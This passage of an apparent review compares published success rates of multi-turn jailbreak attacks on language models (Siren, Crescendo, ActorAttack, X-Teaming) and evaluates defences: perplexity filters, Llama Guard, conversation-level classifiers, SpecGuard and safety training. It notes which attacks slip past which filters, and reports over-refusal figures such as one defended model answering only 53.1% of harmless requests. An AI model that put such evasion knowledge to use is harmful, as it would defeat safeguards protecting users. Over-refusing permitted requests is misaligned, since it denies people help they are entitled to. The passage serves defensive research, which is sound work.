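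Park and colleagues also list Siren at 47.1%, but they took the number from the TROJail paper, so it isn't a third measurement. The newest target in either re-run is gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. Siren scored between 61% and 68% against it, according to the HarmBench judge. These results don't show how Siren would do against models released in 2026.

Other methods' results also vary this much between studies. Feng and colleagues and He and colleagues both attacked gpt-oss-20b with 159 HarmBench requests, using one attempt per request and the HarmBench judge. Feng and colleagues found that Crescendo succeeded more often than ActorAttack, at 35.2% to 14.1%, while He and colleagues found the reverse, with 10.7% for Crescendo and 40.9% for ActorAttack. One difference is that Feng and colleagues had both methods write their messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, so the messages were not responses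 to gpt-oss-20b. He and colleagues limited Crescendo to five turns and one retry after a refusal.

Some studies allow far more attempts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) gives Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming 20 attempts per goal, with up to ten turns in each. A complete method's published success rate also depends on both the quality of its messages and its rules for retrying and stopping. *MT-JailBench* (2026) separates these effects by swapping parts between methods. For example, it combines Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's way of revising them and directing the conversation.

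### Would repeated single messages do as well?

Because a model's replies vary, an attacker can sometimes succeed by repeating the same message. Suppose the bookshop assistant refuses to name the murderer four times out of five. A customer who asks the same question in three new chats has about a 49% chance of getting at least one answer. A three-message conversation with a 49% success rate would be no better than asking three times.

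According to He and colleagues, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that multi-turn attacks that make the request directly often gain little over repeated single-turn attempts, and that conversations can cause the judge to make additional errors. This argument applies less clearly to Siren, which splits up the request and disguises it.

Zhao and Zhang didn't test simply repeating single messages. Their closest comparison is with PAIR, which makes repeated single-turn attempts. With Mistral-7B as the attacker in both cases, PAIR scored 26% against GPT-4o and Siren scored 70%. But only Siren's attacker was specially trained, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra turns.

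The untrained attacker from the ablation is a fairer comparison with PAIR. It did worse than PAIR against GPT-4o and Claude, about as well against Qwen2.5-7B, and clearly better only against Mistral-7B, where its success rate was 64% and PAIR's was 31.5%. So without training, using several turns gave no visible benefit against the commercial models.

He et al. tried to give single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target as multi-turn ones. With five attempts, PAIR averaged a 20.1% success rate, compared with Siren's 64.8%. A stronger single-turn method, AutoDAN-Turbo, builds a library of attack strategies and reuses those that worked. On HarmBench requests, it scored 71.1% against Qwen2.5-7B, close to Siren's 74.6%, but only 3.8% against gpt-oss-20b, where Siren scored 67.1%. Siren's advantage over good single-turn attacks thus seems to depend heavily on the target.

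A single-turn attacker can succeed far more often when it gets many attempts. Feng and colleagues tested Jailbreak-R1, a trained single-turn attacker, against GPT-4.1-mini on HarmBench requests. It succeeded on 15.1% of them with one attempt and 93.5% with fifty. Their multi-turn attacker, SEMA, reached 79.8% with one attempt and 96.8% with five. The two attackers were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using multiple turns.

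Feng and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, in which they trained versions of SEMA with different turn limits and tested them with one attempt per goal. Success improved as the limit rose from one turn to seven, then fell at ten. Their judge marks only the last reply, so a longer conversation gave the attacker no additional chances to succeed, and the earlier messages must have made the last one more effective. None of these studies reports the same experiment for Siren. It would require training a single-message version on the same goals and giving it as many attempts as Siren has turns.

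## Defences tested against Siren and similar attacks

Zhao and Zhang measured the success rates above without adding any defence of their own. They also looked at two kinds of filter that a developer could place around a model. Other researchers have since tested filters that read whole conversations, and have trained models to resist multi-turn attacks.

### Filters for unnatural text

GCG adds a string of characters that no person would write, and a filter can detect such a string without understanding it. The usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a message of $N$ tokens,

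$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P(y_k \mid y_{<k})\right)$$

Siren's messages have an average perplexity of about 39, the value a text would have if the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 39. Zhao and Zhang report averages of 3,683 for GCG, 61 for ActorAttack and 24 for PAIR. A filter with a limit of several hundred would therefore stop a typical GCG message but let through typical messages from the other three methods.

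Zhao and Zhang didn't run a perplexity filter, and they give only averages, with no figure for ordinary users. But such a filter has little to detect in a fluent conversation. The questions in the bookshop example are normal English, and a limit low enough to stop them would presumably stop many harmless customers too. A limit on length wouldn't help either, because Siren's messages are only about a quarter as long as PAIR's.

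### Llama Guard 3 as a filter and as a judge

Llama Guard 3 8B is a guard model based on Llama 3.1 that classifies text by its meaning. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, its input contains a list of unsafe categories and a conversation with the user's and assistant's messages marked. It can label either users' messages or a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe (Cloudflare, *llama-guard-3-8b*). When it checks replies, the label applies to the last one (Ollama, *llama-guard3*).

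Zhao and Zhang placed Llama Guard 3 between the target and the user and let through only the replies it labelled safe. In a separate analysis, they used Llama Guard to judge Siren's attacks. The table gives the results for the Mistral-7B attacker trained on both styles.

| Target | Success without filter (%) | Success with filter (%) | Success without filter, Llama Guard as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
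| Mistral-7B | 89.8 | 36.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 14 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 24 | 2 |

The filter greatly reduced Siren's success, but this is hard to reconcile with the last column. If the tests on Gemini used 50 goals, the filter prevented 32 successes. As a judge, Llama Guard counted only one success in the same 50, and a filter that flags only one reply in 50 can't block 32 attacks.

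The versions may have differed, since Zhao and Zhang specify Llama Guard 3 8B for the filter but only "LLaMA-Guard" for the judge. The input may also have differed. Llama Guard can receive a reply alone or with the conversation, and the tests in *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) gave it only the user's messages.

Another possibility is that the filter checked every reply, while the judge marked only the last. Blocking an early reply would also give the attacker less to build on in its next message. But this alone would explain the gap only if Llama Guard flagged the early replies, which are usually milder, far more often than the final ones. The paper doesn't settle the question, so the size of the filter's effect is uncertain.

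An outside test found much less protection. In *TRACE*, a paper on a defence that happens to share its name with He and colleagues' attack, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to multi-turn conversations. They used it to protect Llama-3.1-8B against seven multi-turn attacks, not including Siren. The attacks' average success rate fell from 74.9% to 55.1%. ActorAttack's rate fell from 45.0% to 20.8%, but X-Teaming's barely changed, from 90.8% to 89.2%. With the filter, the model also fully answered slightly fewer harmless requests on sensitive subjects, 90.3% compared with 93.0% without it.

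Some commercial services already have filters of this kind. When Zhao and Zhang attacked the larger model Qwen2.5-72B through its online interface, most failed attempts returned the notice "content filtered" instead of a refusal. Published success rates against commercial models may therefore reflect a filter as well as the model's safety training.

### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

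Suppose the bookshop customer asks whom the inspector arrests, and the assistant answers "the gardener". The reply gives away the ending, but a filter can detect this only if it receives the question as well as the reply.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers, which checked users' messages and the model's replies separately, had this problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which checks the user's message and then the reply as the model writes it, both in the context of the conversation.

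Human red-teamers tried to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 such weaknesses in the earlier system with 695,000 queries, and two in the new one with 226,000. The new system's rate per query was about half as high, but at the earlier rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four weaknesses, so chance could explain much of the difference. The two systems also protected different Claude models.

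Rereading the whole conversation after every exchange costs more than checking each exchange separately. For four exchanges of 500 tokens each, rereading processes 500 + 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 5,000 tokens, while separate checks process 2,000. At the price Cloudflare lists for Llama Guard 3, 5,000 tokens cost about a quarter of a cent, which is little for one conversation but adds up for a service with millions of users. Storing and reusing earlier computations can avoid some of this work.

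Anthropic's exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the earlier system. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers the protected model already computes while writing. The probe checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. With this and other improvements, the final system needed 3.5% of the earlier system's computation. Testers sent it about 198,000 queries over about 1,700 hours of work and found one serious weakness. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the main programme had found attacks that worked across the questions on an intermediate version, but this took substantial effort and automated tools.

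In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's first published version refused 0.38% and added 23% to the cost of running the model. The more recent system that the testers attacked refused 0.073%, so the improvement over it is smaller.

This is strong evidence that a developer can check whole conversations with little compute and few needless refusals. It is weaker evidence about defending against Siren, because the classifiers cover only certain weapons, while the requests in AdvBench cover many kinds of harm. The probe also needs access to the protected model's internals, so a customer couldn't add one to a closed model.

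Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, developed a monitor that needs only the text of a conversation. It uses fixed text-matching rules to establish up to 15 facts about each turn, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim and whether the assistant has given detailed instructions. It then looks for ten forbidden patterns, six of which span two consecutive turns. These six have the form

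$$\mathbf{F}(H \wedge \mathbf{X}\,G)$$

which means that condition $H$ holds at some turn and condition $G$ holds at the next. In the bookshop, $H$ might be that the customer has asked for the ending, and $G$ that the customer returns to the subject and the assistant reveals part of it. Every pattern requires some substantive help from the assistant, so a forbidden question alone doesn't raise an alarm. When the monitor does raise one, it identifies the turns and words responsible, which a reviewer can then check.

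Li, Chen and colleagues compared their monitor with four guard models that received one exchange at a time. If a guard model flagged any exchange, it counted as flagging the whole conversation. The table shows the share of positive conversations detected and the share of negative ones flagged by mistake. SafeMTData contains ActorAttack conversations, and SafeDialBench is a test collection of multi-turn safety dialogues.

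| Monitor | SafeMTData, detected (%) | SafeMTData, false alarms (%) | SafeDialBench in English, detected (%) | SafeDialBench in English, false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 53.9 | 2.2 | 48.8 | 0.9 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 58.3 | 6.5 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 5.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 13.5 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| SpecGuard | 90.7 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 10.7 |

The guard models missed many attacks when they checked each exchange separately. SpecGuard uses earlier turns, but it also uses a different method, so comparing it with the guard models doesn't show how much the earlier turns helped. Giving the same guard models the whole conversation would help measure that. The SafeMTData result is also limited, because every positive example comes from ActorAttack and is labelled positive even if the target refuses at the end. A monitor can therefore score well by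 recognising how ActorAttack builds a conversation. SpecGuard wrongly flagged about one in nine of the English dialogues that contained no violation.

A defence that works against one attack may not work against another. Miah and colleagues also tested NBF, a filter that learns a boundary between safe and unsafe conversations. It reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 45.0% to 7.5%, but X-Teaming's only from 90.8% to 85.8%.

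### Safety training on multi-turn conversations

Developers can also train the target model on examples of multi-turn attacks. Ren and colleagues built SafeMTData from ActorAttack conversations. They found the first turn where a model began to give harmful content and trained the model to refuse at that point. Rahman and colleagues later released XGuard-Train, a much larger set of about 30,000 conversations generated with X-Teaming, for the same kind of training.

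He et al. made a third dataset with their own attacker, TRACE. They ran it on 5,000 harmful requests and kept the 4,464 successful conversations. From these they selected about 4,800 directly harmful replies, which a language model rewrote as refusals or safe alternatives. They also selected about 2,200 replies that were harmless in themselves but had helped a later message succeed. The rewritten versions of these still answer the question and state the limits of acceptable use, but leave out details that could help with the harmful goal. In the bookshop example, the assistant might still list the surviving characters but add that it won't discuss how the story ends. He et al. then used DPO to train the target to prefer the rewritten replies to the originals.

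They tested these datasets on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the success rates of three multi-turn attacks and two collections of single-turn jailbreaks (DAN and the adversarial part of WildGuardTest), then accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. MUSE-A is another multi-turn workflow method.

| Safety training added | ActorAttack (%) | MUSE-A (%) | TRACE (%) | DAN, single-turn (%) | WildGuardTest, single-turn (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
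|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 51.6 | 87.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 | 86.5 |
| SafeMTData | 3.1 | 9.4 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 41.8 | 81.0 |
| TRACE's data | 15.7 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 84.5 |

Both datasets gave substantial protection against all three multi-turn attacks, including attacks that had not supplied the training examples. Still, SafeMTData worked better against ActorAttack, and TRACE's data against TRACE. He and colleagues don't describe retraining their attacker against the defended models, so the low attack success rates may not hold against an attacker retrained that way.

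On the other tests, training on SafeMTData made the model much more resistant to the DAN jailbreaks but slightly more vulnerable to those in WildGuardTest. The model also got about 73 more of the 1,319 mathematics questions wrong, compared with about 26 more after training on TRACE's data. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed with either dataset. He and colleagues say their training avoids unnecessary refusals, but the mathematics and MMLU tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

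They also say the harmless-looking replies help the model intervene early, but leaving these replies out of the training data made little difference to safety. ActorAttack's success rate was 17.6% without them and 15.7% with them, and TRACE's was 10.1% without them and 9.4% with them. If the test used the 159 HarmBench requests from the main experiments, the difference is three requests for ActorAttack and one for TRACE. Most of the protection seems to come from the rewritten harmful replies.

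This test did not include Siren, although He and colleagues had already run it against the undefended Qwen2.5-7B for their comparison of attacks. It is therefore unknown how much either dataset would reduce Siren's success.

Miah and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests. X-Guard, the model defended with Rahman and colleagues' approach, reduced the average success rate of the seven attacks from 74.9% to 44.4%. The share of harmless requests answered in full fell from 93.0% to 87.5%. STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety before it answers, reduced attack success to 31.4%, but the model fully answered only 53.1% of harmless requests.

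Miah and colleagues' defence also makes the model reason first, but about the course of the conversation. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation and weighs an innocent explanation of the user's messages against a hostile one. It then answers in full, answers with limits or declines. The training data included attacks, ordinary conversations and harmless conversations on sensitive subjects. Average attack success fell to 14.5%, while the model still answered 93.3% of harmless requests in full. The reasoning added about 250 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and about 520 during attacks.

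This defence's training data included conversations from five of the seven attacks. The other two are a better guide to how it might perform against an unfamiliar attack such as Siren. Their success rates fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%.
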